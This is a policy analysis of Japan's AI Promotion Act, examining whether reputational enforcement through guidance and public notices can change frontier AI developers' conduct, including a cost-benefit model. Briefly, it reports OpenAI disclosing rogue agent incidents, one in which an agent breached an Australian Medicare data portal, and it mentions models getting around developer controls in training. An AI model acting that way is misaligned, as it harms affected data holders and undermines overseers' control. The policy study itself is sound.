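# Whether reputational enforcement in Japan can restrain frontier AI developers

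## What Japan's government can do to an AI developer under the current law

The AI Promotion Act is Japan's general law on artificial intelligence (AI), in full force since September 2025. Most of its 28 articles concern the state's own work, such as drawing up a national plan, building computing facilities and training specialists. Article 16 also lets the government look into harmful cases and give the companies involved guidance, which is an official request to change conduct that the recipient has no legal duty to follow. The Act contains no fines or binding orders, so any influence it has on a company comes from guidance and the prospect of a public notice, in which the government names a company or service and says what is wrong with it. Reputational enforcement is the use of these tools, instead of legal penalties, to try to change conduct.

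Whether reputational enforcement can work depends a good deal on which company it targets. A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in the United States, and nearly all other frontier developers are also foreign to Japan. The lower house Cabinet Committee's *附帯決議* (2025), a resolution attached to the bill in the Diet, Japan's parliament, noted that foreign products made up much of the generative AI in use in Japan. The Cabinet Office drafted the law, and its *内閣法制局御説明資料* (2025), notes for the government's legal reviewers, says that American technology giants hold the information on basic AI research between them and keep it private.

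### A law meant to speed AI up

The Cabinet Office's summary of the bill, *AI法案概要*, gives the government's two reasons for wanting a law. The first is that Japan was behind other countries in AI investment and use. It attracted about $700 million of private AI investment in 2023, twelfth in the world, compared with about $67 billion in the United States. Only 9% of individuals in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46% of Americans and 56% of Chinese. The second is that the public was uneasy about AI. In a KPMG survey, only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules made AI safe to use, and 77% thought AI needed regulation.

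In its notes, the Cabinet Office described public unease as a major reason why AI was not spreading in Japan, so the drafters treated preventing harm partly as a way to get more people to use the technology. An official who thinks this way has good reason to act on a scandal that frightens users, but less reason to slow down a model that users like.

The cabinet sent the bill to the Diet on 28 February 2025, according to *AI新法を読み解く* (Fukuoka 2025), a newsletter by a lawyer who had sat on the government's study group. The Diet passed it on 28 May, according to *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The law was promulgated on 4 June, and most of the text, including the articles that matter for companies, took effect that day. It came fully into force on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*, when the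 remaining provisions created the AI Strategic Headquarters, a body of all cabinet ministers under the prime minister. An amending bill outlined on 27 November 2026 would add duties, orders and penalties, but it had not reached the Diet by early December, so the 2025 text is still the law.

### The duty to cooperate

Article 7 of the AI Promotion Act applies to anyone who intends to develop or provide products or services that use AI, or to use AI in a business. They "must cooperate" with national and local government measures, in the wording of the government's English version on Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development...* (2025).

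Under the law, businesses "must" cooperate, which is a stronger duty than some commentators describe. The drafters chose "must" deliberately. The Cabinet Office explained that companies are the link between research and society, so the law should call for their cooperation in plain terms. FPF describes a duty to "endeavor to cooperate", a reasonable-efforts clause of a kind common in Japanese statutes, but that wording applies to research institutes in Article 6 and citizens in Article 8.

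Despite its firm verb, Article 7 doesn't compel much, because it doesn't list documents that a company has to hand over, set a deadline or specify a consequence for refusal. *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm One Asia Lawyers, describes it as in substance the only one of the Act's 28 articles addressed to companies, and finds no penalties in the Act. The newsletter also warns against concluding that companies can ignore the Act, because guidelines fill the gap. The ministers of the AI Strategic Headquarters adopted one set in December 2025 under Article 13, which directs the government to write guidelines in line with international norms. Two ministries maintain another, the AI Business Operator Guidelines, whose current version dates from March 2026. An official who wants to tell a developer that it has fallen short would presumably cite these guidelines, since the Act contains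 no safety standard for models.

Different parts of a frontier developer may fall under different articles. Its chatbot clearly falls under Article 7, since the drafters gave services that generate useful information as a typical case. Its research laboratory looks more like one of the institutes that "research and develop" AI under Article 6, which need only endeavour to cooperate. But Article 7 also covers people who *intend* to develop products, so it probably applies to training a commercial model, though a company that objected to a notice could dispute this.

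Foreign developers are also harder for the government to deal with. The AI Strategy Council and AI Institutional Study Group's *中間とりまとめ* (2025), the interim report that preceded the bill, says that excluding foreign companies would put Japanese firms at a disadvantage, but that cooperation from companies abroad is hard to obtain. It recommends that the government consider rules that clearly cover foreign companies and suggests that officials could go through a company's Japanese branch or representative. The Act as passed has no clause on foreign companies. "Any person" in Article 7 is broad enough to include them, but the Act does not require a developer with no office in Japan to appoint a contact for the government.

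### What Article 16 permits

Under Article 16, the government collects information on AI research and use at home and abroad. It analyses cases in which AI development or use, for wrongful purposes or by inappropriate methods, has infringed citizens' rights and interests, and considers how to respond. It also carries out other studies that help to promote AI. Based on the results of this work, it gives guidance, advice and information to research institutes, businesses and "other people", or takes "other necessary measures".

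The Cabinet Office expected to use fairly modest tools. It would collect information through questionnaires and the like, and investigate harmful cases after the event. Its examples of wrongful or inappropriate conduct include training a model on virus-writing data so that amateurs can produce malware, training on a site known to carry pirated works without any safeguard against copying them, and cloning a voice for fraud. They also include an employee typing customers' personal data into a chatbot without checking where the data goes. Most of these are familiar offences committed with AI, and none involves a model whose general abilities are dangerous in themselves.

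The case-analysis clause in Article 16 covers infringements that have occurred, but frontier safety is often concerned with harm that has not happened yet. The two panels had wanted fact-finding and guidance also when a serious problem was likely to arise. The clause on other studies partly allows this, because it is loose enough to cover an inquiry into a new model that has hurt nobody. An official could then give guidance based on the study, but the developer could reply, with some justification, that there is no case of the kind Article 16 describes.

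The government also cannot force anyone to answer its questions. Article 25 lets the AI Strategic Headquarters request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and public corporations. It may only "ask for necessary cooperation" from anyone else, and only where it finds this particularly necessary. The drafters had interviews with outside experts in mind. The Act gives the government no power to enter premises, inspect a model or demand test results, so an inquiry under Article 16 can fail because the company doesn't answer.

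### Whether the government may name a company

Article 16 of the Act contains no procedure for publishing a company's identity. It doesn't set a threshold of seriousness, give the company a right of reply, or say which official decides. The Act never uses the word "name" in the sense of publicly identifying a company, though many accounts describe it as a "name and shame" law.

The expectation that the government would name companies dates from the weeks before the bill. Jiji Press' *悪質事業者名を公表 AI法案、罰則見送り* (2025) reported on 20 January 2025, citing government officials, that the bill would let the state investigate malicious cases that existing law didn't cover, guide the business directly, and then publish its name. The bill would not include penalties or improvement orders. Commentators took up the idea, and FPF, which credits Japanese news outlets for it, wrote only that the government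 would likely have this authority. But the Cabinet Office's drafting notes from the same month contain an Article 16 with almost the wording that later became law, and the explanation beside it mentions policy reviews and public warnings about cases that could infringe people's rights, but not naming companies. Either officials dropped the plan or they thought the general wording already covered it, and the two documents don't show which.

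There is a decent argument that the law's general wording covers a public notice naming a dangerous chatbot to protect its users. The government may provide information to "other people", a phrase broad enough to include the public, and may take other necessary measures. A warning that didn't name the chatbot would be of little use. The two panels had also recommended telling the public what an investigation found.

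A notice meant to punish fits the article less well, because the article contains no sanctions. Officials would be imposing one if they published a company's name because it ignored their guidance rather than to warn users. The panels also asked the government to respect trade secrets when it informs the public, and to guard against arbitrary use of its powers when it asks companies for cooperation. A foreign developer with good lawyers would cite those requests when objecting to such a notice.

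Because there is no set procedure, officials can speak quickly, without a hearing or a finding of breach. But nothing obliges them to speak, and a developer deciding whether to comply can't look up when a notice would follow. The threat is weaker because its legal footing is uncertain and officials may never carry it out.

### Why the Act has no penalties

Minoru Kiuchi, then minister for science and technology policy, said the government had based the bill on the panels' interim report, according to the minutes of the AI Strategy Council's 2 June meeting (*第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨*, 2025). That report's reasoning on penalties is therefore the best guide to why the Act has none.

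The panels accepted that penalties make rules more effective, because a public body can use force. But they also noted that regulation can damage a young field, and that defining an offence clearly enough to punish it takes time. Guidelines are quicker to change, but they depend on companies choosing to follow them. The panels favoured respecting companies' own initiative and keeping legal regulation for matters where voluntary effort cannot be expected.

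The panels gave particular weight to the concern that Japanese companies take legal compliance so seriously that a new rule may make them hold back from research and products it doesn't prohibit. That may well be true of Japanese companies, but it is not obviously true of OpenAI or Google, and the same panels had recorded that foreign businesses supply most of the generative AI in use in Japan. An argument for leniency based on the caution of domestic firms therefore doesn't apply to the firms that build the most capable models.

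The panels also argued that writing a duty into law disciplines businesses inside and outside Japan to some degree, even without a penalty. They offered no case or figure in support. FPF similarly argues from culture that Japanese business places a high premium on reputation, so damage to a brand may be a powerful deterrent "within the Japanese industry context". That qualification leaves open how well reputation would deter a company whose customers, investors and rivals are mostly outside Japan.

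The panels also thought that existing laws should cover most AI risks, and they drew up a table matching each risk to the statutes that apply. For example, fraud with a cloned voice falls under the Penal Code, and a faulty self-driving car falls under product liability. The table lists no relevant law for the risk that people lose control of an artificial general intelligence (a system as capable as a human across most tasks). A company that commits fraud with AI in Japan can be prosecuted whatever the AI Promotion Act contains, but for risks specific to frontier models, the government may have only guidance and publicity.

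A small fine would not change this. FPF puts the maximum fine under South Korea's AI law at 30 million won, about $21,000, which a frontier developer would hardly notice. The European Union's fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. How much Japan gave up by leaving penalties out depends on whether it would otherwise have chosen fines like South Korea's or the EU's.

### A strong and a weak version of the claim

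The panels' test of whether voluntary effort can be expected is the right one for reputational enforcement, but the answer depends on how much effort the government asks for.

The strong form of the claim is that public criticism from the Japanese government can by itself lead a developer to make costly safety decisions, such as postponing a release, paying for months of further testing, or removing a profitable ability from a model worldwide. The weak form is that such criticism leads to cheap or local changes, such as a clearer warning, a faster reply to complaints, or a filter that works only for users in Japan. The weak form could be true and useful even if the strong form is false. Evidence for the weak form is easily mistaken for evidence for the strong form, because a company that fixes an embarrassing feature within a week looks responsive even if it would never delay a model.

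For either to hold, the government must find out about a problem, and a notice must then make the developer lose customers, contracts or standing with other governments. That loss must be greater than what the developer would lose by changing course while its competitors carry on. The developer must also expect something worse if it ignores the guidance. And ministers must be willing to criticise a company whose products the country uses and may badly want.

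These conditions affect the two versions very differently. A filter for Japanese users is cheap, so a little embarrassment may be enough to make a developer add one, and competition hardly affects the decision. A developer that postpones a release can lose its lead, so the notice has to do it serious harm or the threat behind the notice has to be real. But a developer won't add even the filter if the government never learns of the problem or chooses to say nothing about it.

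## What the government must know before it can name a developer

Officials have to state in a public notice what a company did wrong, so they need evidence before they can issue one. That evidence is easier to get for some kinds of conduct than for others. Anyone with an account can see what a chatbot produces, and anyone can read a developer's published safety policies or notice that it never released a document it promised. But outsiders can't learn what data went into a model, how it performed in the developer's own tests before release, or what went wrong inside the laboratory unless the company or an employee tells them.

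### Conduct that outsiders can see

Officials can act fairly quickly on conduct they can see. In January 2026, people were using Grok, the AI service of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make fake sexual images of real people on the social network X. The Cabinet Office asked X Corp, which runs X, for immediate improvements, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency, reported that the Cabinet Office was worried about how easy it was to create fake content. Officials needed no documents from the company to reach that view, and they could test for themselves whether the service had changed.

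A missing document is nearly as easy to spot if the developer promised it or a guideline calls for it. When a company releases a model without the safety assessment it promised, an official can say so and the company can hardly dispute it. But a company can also publish an assessment that leaves out the most worrying result, and an official who reads it won't know that the result is missing.

### Conduct that only the developer can see

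Much of what matters for frontier safety happens before release. Suppose officials suspect that a developer released a model knowing it could help with cyberattacks. To show this, they would need the developer's test results and a record of how its managers responded, but the AI Promotion Act gives them no power to demand either.

The two panels whose work led to the Act said in their interim report that officials have to establish which kind of model causes a risk, which property of the model is responsible, and whom the risk affects. They also pointed out that a developer often passes its model to another company, which trains it further and sells the finished service. The model's abilities and risks can change in the process. An official who finds a fault in the service may therefore not know which of the two companies to name.

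Secrecy makes this harder. The panels accepted that information about research is often confidential, and advised companies along this chain to share only what is necessary. A developer can make the same argument to an official who asks for its test results.

The problem is worst for dangers that rarely materialise. In a review of Japan's approach for the journal *Risk Sciences*, summarised in KeAi's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it* (2026), Shuo Wang and Hiromi Yokoyama caution that voluntary compliance gives weak protection against rare, high-impact events. Lack of information is probably part of the reason. Victims of fake images complain, but nobody may have cause to complain about a model that could help someone build a weapon until someone uses it to do so.

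### Businesses that did not cooperate

The panels wrote that fact-finding could not work without companies' cooperation. Jiji Press reported in December 2024 that they wanted a law allowing the government to ask developers in Japan and abroad to cooperate. The duty to cooperate in Article 7 followed from that recommendation.

Despite the duty, some businesses have not cooperated with the government's inquiries under Article 16, according to the working group, a Cabinet Office panel that has reviewed the Act since October. The group said this in an outline of its conclusions on 18 November 2026, as the news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026). The group did not name the businesses or identify the inquiries.

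The working group's statement is good evidence that a company can decline to answer, but weak evidence about frontier developers. The businesses could be American AI companies or small Japanese ones, and "not cooperating" could mean ignoring every letter or refusing a single question about trade secrets. The working group also gave no count. It was arguing for stronger powers, so it had more reason to mention failed inquiries than successful ones.

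Its members had given a more mixed picture at their first meeting on 28 October. The seven include academics, lawyers, the chief executive of an AI company and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. The official minutes record their remarks without naming the speakers, and 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) quotes several. One member said that voluntary information gathering works in some places and not in others, and that the time may have come to require some disclosures by law.

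One member asked whether Article 16 lets officials request a report when infringement is only threatened. A developer's lawyers can also regard that point as unsettled if the government's advisers do.

A member also noted that Japan's sector laws apply close to the point where AI is used, which leaves no rules for the stage when companies develop and experiment with models. Outsiders can see less of this stage than of any other. If a model behaves dangerously during training but harms nobody, no sector law requires the developer to tell the government.

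The working group proposes a legal duty to report, but that is still only a proposal.

### What the AI Safety Institute can test

The government could learn some things by testing models itself, without asking developers. Japan set up its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in February 2024. A year later, the panels described it as a hub for knowledge about AI safety that was building links with institutions at home and abroad and writing guidance on how to evaluate AI. This work helps others test models, but it doesn't by itself produce findings about a particular company.

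AISI's role has since grown. In November 2025 the Cabinet Office planned for it to carry out technical evaluations of AI models, based on the government's AI guidelines. The working group's outline a year later describes AISI as already evaluating the safety of models, and proposes a larger role but does not specify how large.

AISI staff can question a public chatbot as any customer can. They can also download a model whose developer has released the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and study it on their own computers. But they need the developer's consent to test a model before release, to try a version without its safety filters, or to read the logs of an internal incident.

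AISI can establish some findings with only public access to a model. If a chatbot writes working malware for anyone who asks, AISI can demonstrate it, and the Cabinet Office can put the result in a notice. AISI learns less from a refusal, because the model may still have the ability and a more skilful user may get around the filter. Testing the finished product also cannot show that the developer skipped its own checks or overruled its safety staff.

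Testing will matter more if Japan decides to single out models by their capabilities. Several laws abroad set a threshold based on the amount of computing used in training, which a company can report as a single number. A member of the working group said that this amount would fall over time, so Japan would need to measure capabilities as well. AISI is the obvious body to do that, but it would need access to the most capable models to know where the capability threshold lies.

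Some of that knowledge could come from abroad. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* (2026), the government's draft revision of its AI plan in June 2026 relied on closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers to deal with misuse. Anthropic's Japanese arm asked the working group for a system in which one evaluation of a model would count in every country. This would save everyone work and give a small institute results it couldn't produce alone. Japan would also depend on tests that another body designed, and on that body's willingness to share the details.

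### What developers choose to disclose

The developer is the government's main source of information about incidents inside a laboratory. OpenAI has been unusually forthcoming about misbehavior by its AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. By 16 October 2026 it had published 19 such cases. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that most of them dated from May or June. An official in Tokyo can read the list and ask whether any of the same agents were serving Japanese customers.

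But the company decides what goes on such a list and when. Officials can't tell whether the 19 cases are all of them or only those OpenAI was willing to publish. A rival with no list may have had fewer incidents, or may have searched less thoroughly for them. Even a government whose own systems are involved can learn of an incident late. Australia learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June.

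Companies also give the government information that the public can't see. The Cabinet Office invited six companies to address the working group on 11 November and later published the papers of four. It marked the other two companies' papers, from OpenAI's Japanese arm and the Japanese developer Sakana AI, as not public. Confidentiality may well make companies more frank with officials. It also makes their answers harder to use in a notice, because a company will probably say less next time if the government publishes what it said in private.

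### Whether publicity punishes candour

A serious objection to reputational enforcement is that it could punish developers for disclosing their failures, since critics can't cite what a secretive developer never publishes. If Japan based its notices on published incidents, OpenAI would be an early candidate because it had been open. Other developers would learn to keep quiet, and the government would know less than it did before it issued any notices.

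The objection is strongest for internal incidents, because officials have few other ways to learn of them. It is weak for cases like Grok, where the images were public regardless of what xAI disclosed. OpenAI also kept adding to its list after the first cases became public, which is some evidence against the objection. But press coverage is different from an official rebuke, and nobody has yet seen how a developer's disclosures change after Japan uses them against it.

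Officials could reduce the problem by using notices to criticise a company for leaving the fault unrepaired, or for waiting months to tell those affected, rather than for having had an incident. Condemning a company for the incident itself discourages disclosure, while criticising the delay makes prompt disclosure the safer course. Officials would find this distinction hardest to keep when an incident was in the headlines and ministers wanted to look firm, but they would have to keep to it then too.

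The government could also name companies for not answering its questions. It could send the same questions to every large developer and publish a list of which ones answered. Officials would need to know only that they asked and got no reply, so a company couldn't avoid being named by keeping information secret. The legal basis would also be firmer than for a notice about safety, because officials could cite the duty to cooperate.

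Publishing a list of companies that do not reply would discourage outright refusal much more than evasion. A company could send a reply with no useful information, so officials would have to judge whether answers were complete. It could also report that it had no incidents, and the government would have no means of checking.

A reporting duty that applied to every developer would go further, because a candid developer would no longer stand out. Anthropic told the working group that voluntary efforts by developers are "insufficient", and supported binding reports on serious incidents and a risk report every six months. A company that already discloses a lot stands to gain from a rule that makes its rivals do the same. Google wanted a narrower rule that limited incident reports to cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan. That would leave out a near miss in an American laboratory,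 even if Japanese customers were using the same model.

### Why the uncooperative businesses remain unnamed

The government has publicly named at least one company for not responding. At a press conference on 16 January 2026, Kimi Onoda, then minister for AI strategy, said that X Corp had not replied to the Cabinet Office's request about Grok, and that the government would consider legal measures if nothing improved. She said this before the government had issued any formal guidance under the Act, which Bernama reported only as a possible next step. A company can be changing its product even if it has not replied to the government. Two days before the press conference, xAI had announced that it had changed Grok to stop users editing images of real people in revealing clothing, according to The Star's *Probe into Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026).

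The working group's outline doesn't name the businesses it describes, so X Corp may be one of them. The working group gave no reason for withholding the names, but several are plausible. Onoda could point to images that had already caused an outcry, whereas an unanswered questionnaire may involve no known harm, and announcing it would attract little interest. Without a legal deadline, officials would also have to decide when a slow reply amounted to a refusal.

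Officials may also fear losing companies' cooperation. Wang and Yokoyama attribute the force of voluntary guidelines in Japan partly to close coordination between ministries and organised business. Ministries that work this way have reason to settle disagreements in private, because they will need the same companies' help again. They have less reason to do so with a foreign developer that has already stopped answering them.

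Other developers can see that the working group's published account has so far not named the businesses that didn't cooperate. A company that answers an inquiry fully, however, may give officials the material for a notice about its safety. A cautious lawyer could therefore reasonably advise a developer to say as little as possible.

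## What a public notice could cost a developer in the Japanese market

Suppose officials have enough evidence to name a developer and have told the company what they want it to change. The company can then compare the likely cost of a public notice with the cost of doing what they ask. If it cares only about money, it changes course when

p × (J + A + F) > C

Here p is the chance that the government names the company if it carries on as before. If named, the company would lose J in Japan and A abroad. F is the expected cost of later legal action, and C is the cost of the change. F is probably small while the Act has no fines, but it would grow if the Diet passed the proposed penalties.

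### A worked example

Some invented figures illustrate the rule. A developer earns $50 billion a year worldwide, including $2 billion (4%) from Japan. A notice would cost it 5% of its Japanese sales for a year, so J is $100 million. Officials want it to delay a new model worldwide by two weeks, which would cost it 10% of its revenue for those weeks, or about $192 million.

If the chance of a notice is one half, the company prefers the delay only if J, A and F total more than about $385 million. Japan accounts for $100 million of this, so A and F together must exceed about $285 million.

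Now suppose a filter for users in Japan would satisfy the officials and costs $1 million. A 50% chance of losing $100 million is an expected loss of $50 million, so the company's Japanese sales alone justify adding the filter. They would still justify it if the chance of a notice were only 2%, because the expected loss would be $2 million.

The developer's size doesn't affect whether Japanese sales alone justify the delay, because if its revenue doubled, the loss in Japan and the cost of the delay would both double. What matters is Japan's share of its sales and how much of that share it would lose after a notice. If Japan accounts for 4% of sales and there is a 50% chance of a notice, the notice would have to cut Japanese sales by about 19% for a year before they alone justified a two-week delay. A three-month delay would cost $1.25 billion, which is more than the expected loss even if a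 notice drove away every Japanese customer for a year.

One half is a generous guess at the chance of a notice. The government criticised X Corp publicly over Grok, but the working group did not name uncooperative businesses. If a developer put the chance at one in ten, A and F would have to exceed about $1.8 billion to justify the two-week delay.

The example also treats lost sales as lost profit, which exaggerates the damage. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 48% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026. A developer that loses a customer saves some of that cost or can sell the computing time to someone else. The same correction applies to revenue lost to a delay, so it doesn't much help the case for delaying.

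Private guidance, with a believable warning that a public notice will follow, may influence a developer more than the notice itself. Once the government has published a notice, the developer has already suffered some of the loss, so changing course helps only if it wins customers back or prevents something worse.

### Figures for OpenAI and Anthropic

The invented revenue figure is close to OpenAI's. The company told investors that it took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up nearly 50%, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that its sales were running at about $50 billion a year by the end of November. That figure scales recent sales up to twelve months, and OpenAI hasn't yet earned that much in an actual year.

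Anthropic is now larger. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.956 billion in its profile *Anthropic*, citing the papers for the company's stock market listing. That is an annual rate of about $67.8 billion. Sacra estimates a higher annual rate for October, $80 billion.

Japan's share of these revenues is much less certain. For OpenAI, the most useful figures cover ChatGPT's mobile apps. Ariel, in *ChatGPT Crosses $3 Billion in Mobile Revenue, Cementing AI's Paid Future*, estimates that the apps had brought in about $3 billion by the end of 2025, including $181 million (about 6%) from Japan. That made Japan the second-largest market after the United States, which brought in $1.2 billion. The estimate excludes web subscriptions and all of OpenAI's contracts with companies, so Japan's share of total revenue could be quite different.

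The available figure for Anthropic measures use of its chat service, Claude.ai. Japan accounted for 3.7% of that use in 2025 and the United States for 21.6%, according to *Where people use Claude AI the most* (Wanyoike, 2026). In a later sample, Anthropic (2026) listed Japan among the five leading countries, with the United States, India, Britain and South Korea.

Use is a poor guide to revenue, however. Only about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese newswire report on the listing papers, although those countries accounted for 78% of Claude.ai use. If Japan's ratio of revenue to use were typical of those countries, it would have supplied about 1.6% of the company's revenue. Japan is richer than many of them, so its share may well be higher, but 3.7% could be too high.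 Subscriptions brought in less than 20% of Anthropic's revenue, and Claude.ai use may not reflect where its business customers are.

The table applies the rule to these figures, using the same invented assumptions: a notice costs the developer 5% of its Japanese sales for a year, a two-week delay costs it 10% of revenue, and the chance of a notice is one half.

| | Invented example | OpenAI | Anthropic |
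|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $50 billion | $50 billion | $67.8 billion |
| Japan's share | 4% | 6% (share of mobile app revenue) | 3.7% (share of use) |
| Loss in Japan (J) | $100 million | $150 million | $125 million |
| Cost of a two-week delay (C) | $192 million | $192 million | $261 million |
| Further losses (A + F) needed to justify the delay | $285 million | $235 million | $396 million |

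With the lower share of 1.6%, Anthropic's loss in Japan falls to a little over $50 million. In all of these cases, Japanese sales alone easily justify a $1 million filter but don't justify the delay.

Reliable figures for Japan's share of world spending on AI are hard to find, but mobile app revenue again offers a partial check. The United States produced 64% of revenue from AI apps between the start of 2023 and January 2025, according to Appfigures' *The US is the Most Lucrative Market for AI Apps* (2025). Britain, Germany, Canada and China came next, with 4% to 6% each. Japan was outside the top five, so its share can't have been much above 4%.

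That share has probably risen since. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said the company's consumer business in Japan had grown fourfold in a year, according to the trade publication BCN (2025). Japan also climbed from 43rd to 35th in the world for ChatGPT messages per person in the first quarter of 2026, in a ranking that excludes companies' use, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). Japan is evidently a better market for paid subscriptions than its modest use per person suggests.

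The Japanese market is therefore worth perhaps $2 billion or $3 billion a year to OpenAI. Avoiding an even chance of losing all of it for a year would be worth at least $1 billion, about five times the cost of the two-week delay. So the market is big enough to matter, but a notice puts at risk only the sales to customers who choose to leave because of it.

### Whether Japanese customers would leave

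The 5% loss is the least certain number in the calculation, because there is no direct evidence that Japanese companies drop an AI supplier after official criticism. The criticism of Grok concerned fake images on a social network, so it is a poor guide to what a bank or a car maker would do if the government publicly named the developer of its office software.

Companies do change AI suppliers for other reasons. OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%, according to Menlo Ventures estimates cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Report Shows Soaring Enterprise AI Adoption*. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the result, but the shift is large. Quality seems to have worked against Anthropic since then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the company's slower growth in the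 third quarter of 2026 to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals'.

This evidence suggests that buyers aren't locked in for years, but it doesn't show how much weight a Japanese buyer gives to a government notice. A purchasing manager who was already considering a rival might treat a notice as the deciding reason to switch.

A customer that wants to drop a developer needs an alternative, and most of the alternatives are other American developers. If the notice concerns one company's conduct, such as refusing to answer an inquiry, the customer can switch to a rival that did answer. Switching doesn't help if the notice concerns a weakness that all the leading models share, such as helping skilled users find security holes. Going without a frontier model would mean giving up a tool that the customer's competitors still use. A developer should therefore lose more business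 from a notice when its rivals have behaved better.

The cost of a notice also depends on which customers leave. At $20 a month, more than 400,000 individual ChatGPT subscribers would have to cancel for a full year to cost OpenAI $100 million. Losing ten corporate contracts of $10 million each would cost it the same amount. ChatGPT's mobile apps earned an estimated $338 million in December 2025, according to Ariel. If 6% of that came from Japan, losing 5% of Japanese app revenue for a year would cost about $12 million. A notice that frightened only individual subscribers would therefore be enough to justify a cheap filter, but little more.

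A loss of $100 million or more would therefore have to come mainly from corporate customers. These customers are becoming more important to OpenAI, whose business sales doubled in the third quarter of 2026, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026).

Japan has more corporate customers for OpenAI's API, which lets companies build its models into their own software, than any other country outside the United States, according to OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025). A notice would therefore have to persuade many separate companies, some of which have built products that they would need to rework and test again with another model. If the buyers were few and large, a handful of cautious executives could make a notice very expensive for the developer. The ranking is by number of customers, so a few of them may still account for most of the spending.

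OpenAI's managers could easily overlook even a loss of $150 million in a year. The company made an operating loss of about $10.9 billion in the third quarter alone, according to GameBusiness.jp. EconoTimes reports that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. A small fall in Japanese sales would be hard to detect among forecasting errors of that size, and even harder to attribute to a notice.

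The best reply is that losses should be counted over more than one year. A customer that leaves may stay with its new supplier, and developers' sales are growing fast. Suppose the developer in the invented example loses 5% of its Japanese sales for three years, while the market doubles each year. It loses $100 million, then $200 million, then $400 million, for a total of $700 million. Avoiding an even chance of that loss is worth $350 million, which is more than the two-week delay costs.

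That is a reason to take the Japanese market seriously only if the loss lasts. The rapid changes in market share suggest that a developer could win customers back within months by releasing a better model. But a delay might do lasting damage if customers moved to a competitor in the meantime.

### Offices, resellers and partners

Developers have put money and staff into Japan, which suggests that they expect its market to grow. OpenAI opened offices in Tokyo and Singapore before Seoul (안, 2026). In September 2025, Anthropic was planning an office in Tokyo, and it was tripling its workforce outside the United States that year (Malay Mail, 2025). By November 2026 it had a Japanese arm.

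OpenAI has also tried to win over Japanese policymakers. Its *Japan Economic Blueprint* promises to work with them and with industry leaders, and cites estimates that AI could raise Japan's GDP by as much as 16%. A public rebuke from the government would be awkward for a company that presents itself as a partner in national growth. But an office and a policy paper cost very little compared with $50 billion of revenue, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI would accept an expensive delay to protect its position in Japan.

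A public notice may hurt the developers' Japanese partners more than the developers themselves. In April 2025 NTT Data, a large Japanese technology company, became the first firm in the country to resell OpenAI's products, BCN reported. LegalOn Technologies, a Japanese legal software company, is building AI agents with OpenAI's technology, mostly for small and medium-sized businesses. These companies depend on Japanese clients for much of their business, so FPF's argument about reputation applies more to them than to OpenAI.

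A notice could therefore affect a developer through partners such as resellers. A reseller's clients would ask whether the product was still safe to use, and the reseller would ask the developer for an answer to pass on. A large reseller could also recommend a different model for new projects. It would probably ask the developer for things that reassure clients, such as a written explanation, stricter data handling or a way to switch off the disputed feature. It has little reason to ask the developer to delay a worldwide release, because its clients want the new model too.

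Anthropic relies on partners even more. According to 东方财富网, about 47% of its 2025 sales went through companies such as Amazon and Google, which offer Claude to their cloud customers. A Japanese company that buys Claude this way may find it easy to switch, because it can often choose another developer's model on the same cloud service. But it may largely ignore a notice about Anthropic if it thinks of Amazon as its supplier.

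### Changes made only for Japan

A developer can block certain requests or switch off a feature for users in Japan without changing the underlying model. It can use account details, payment cards or internet addresses to tell roughly where users are.

OpenAI already adapts its services to individual countries for commercial reasons. 안 reports that it stores the data of its Korean business and education customers in Korea and is preparing to run its models for them in Korean data centres. Running models there requires processors in the country, so local changes aren't always cheap. But neither change affects how OpenAI trains a model or when it releases one.

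Once a developer has made a local change, it has less reason to make a worldwide one. In the invented example, suppose that the filter for Japanese users cuts the chance of a notice from one half to one tenth. A two-week delay would then prevent an expected loss of only $10 million, which is one tenth of $100 million, but would still cost $192 million. Officials who accept the filter as a first step may use up most of their influence in getting it.

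For some problems, the filter is all Japan needs. If a chatbot gives bad advice about Japanese medicines, a correction that applies only in Japan protects nearly everyone at risk. The filter works much less well when the victim and the user are in different countries. Someone abroad could still use an unfiltered service to make a fake sexual image of a woman in Osaka. A hacker abroad could attack a Japanese hospital with a model that refuses the same request from Tokyo, and a hacker in Tokyo could evade the filter by disguising their location. The filter has no effect on dangers inside the laboratory, such as a model that gets around its developer's controls during training.

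The wording of the guidance partly determines which change the developer makes. If officials ask the developer to stop users in Japan from creating fake sexual images, a local filter is enough. If they ask it to stop anyone from creating such images of people in Japan, it has to change the service in other countries too. The second request protects people in Japan better, but the developer is more likely to refuse it because complying costs more.

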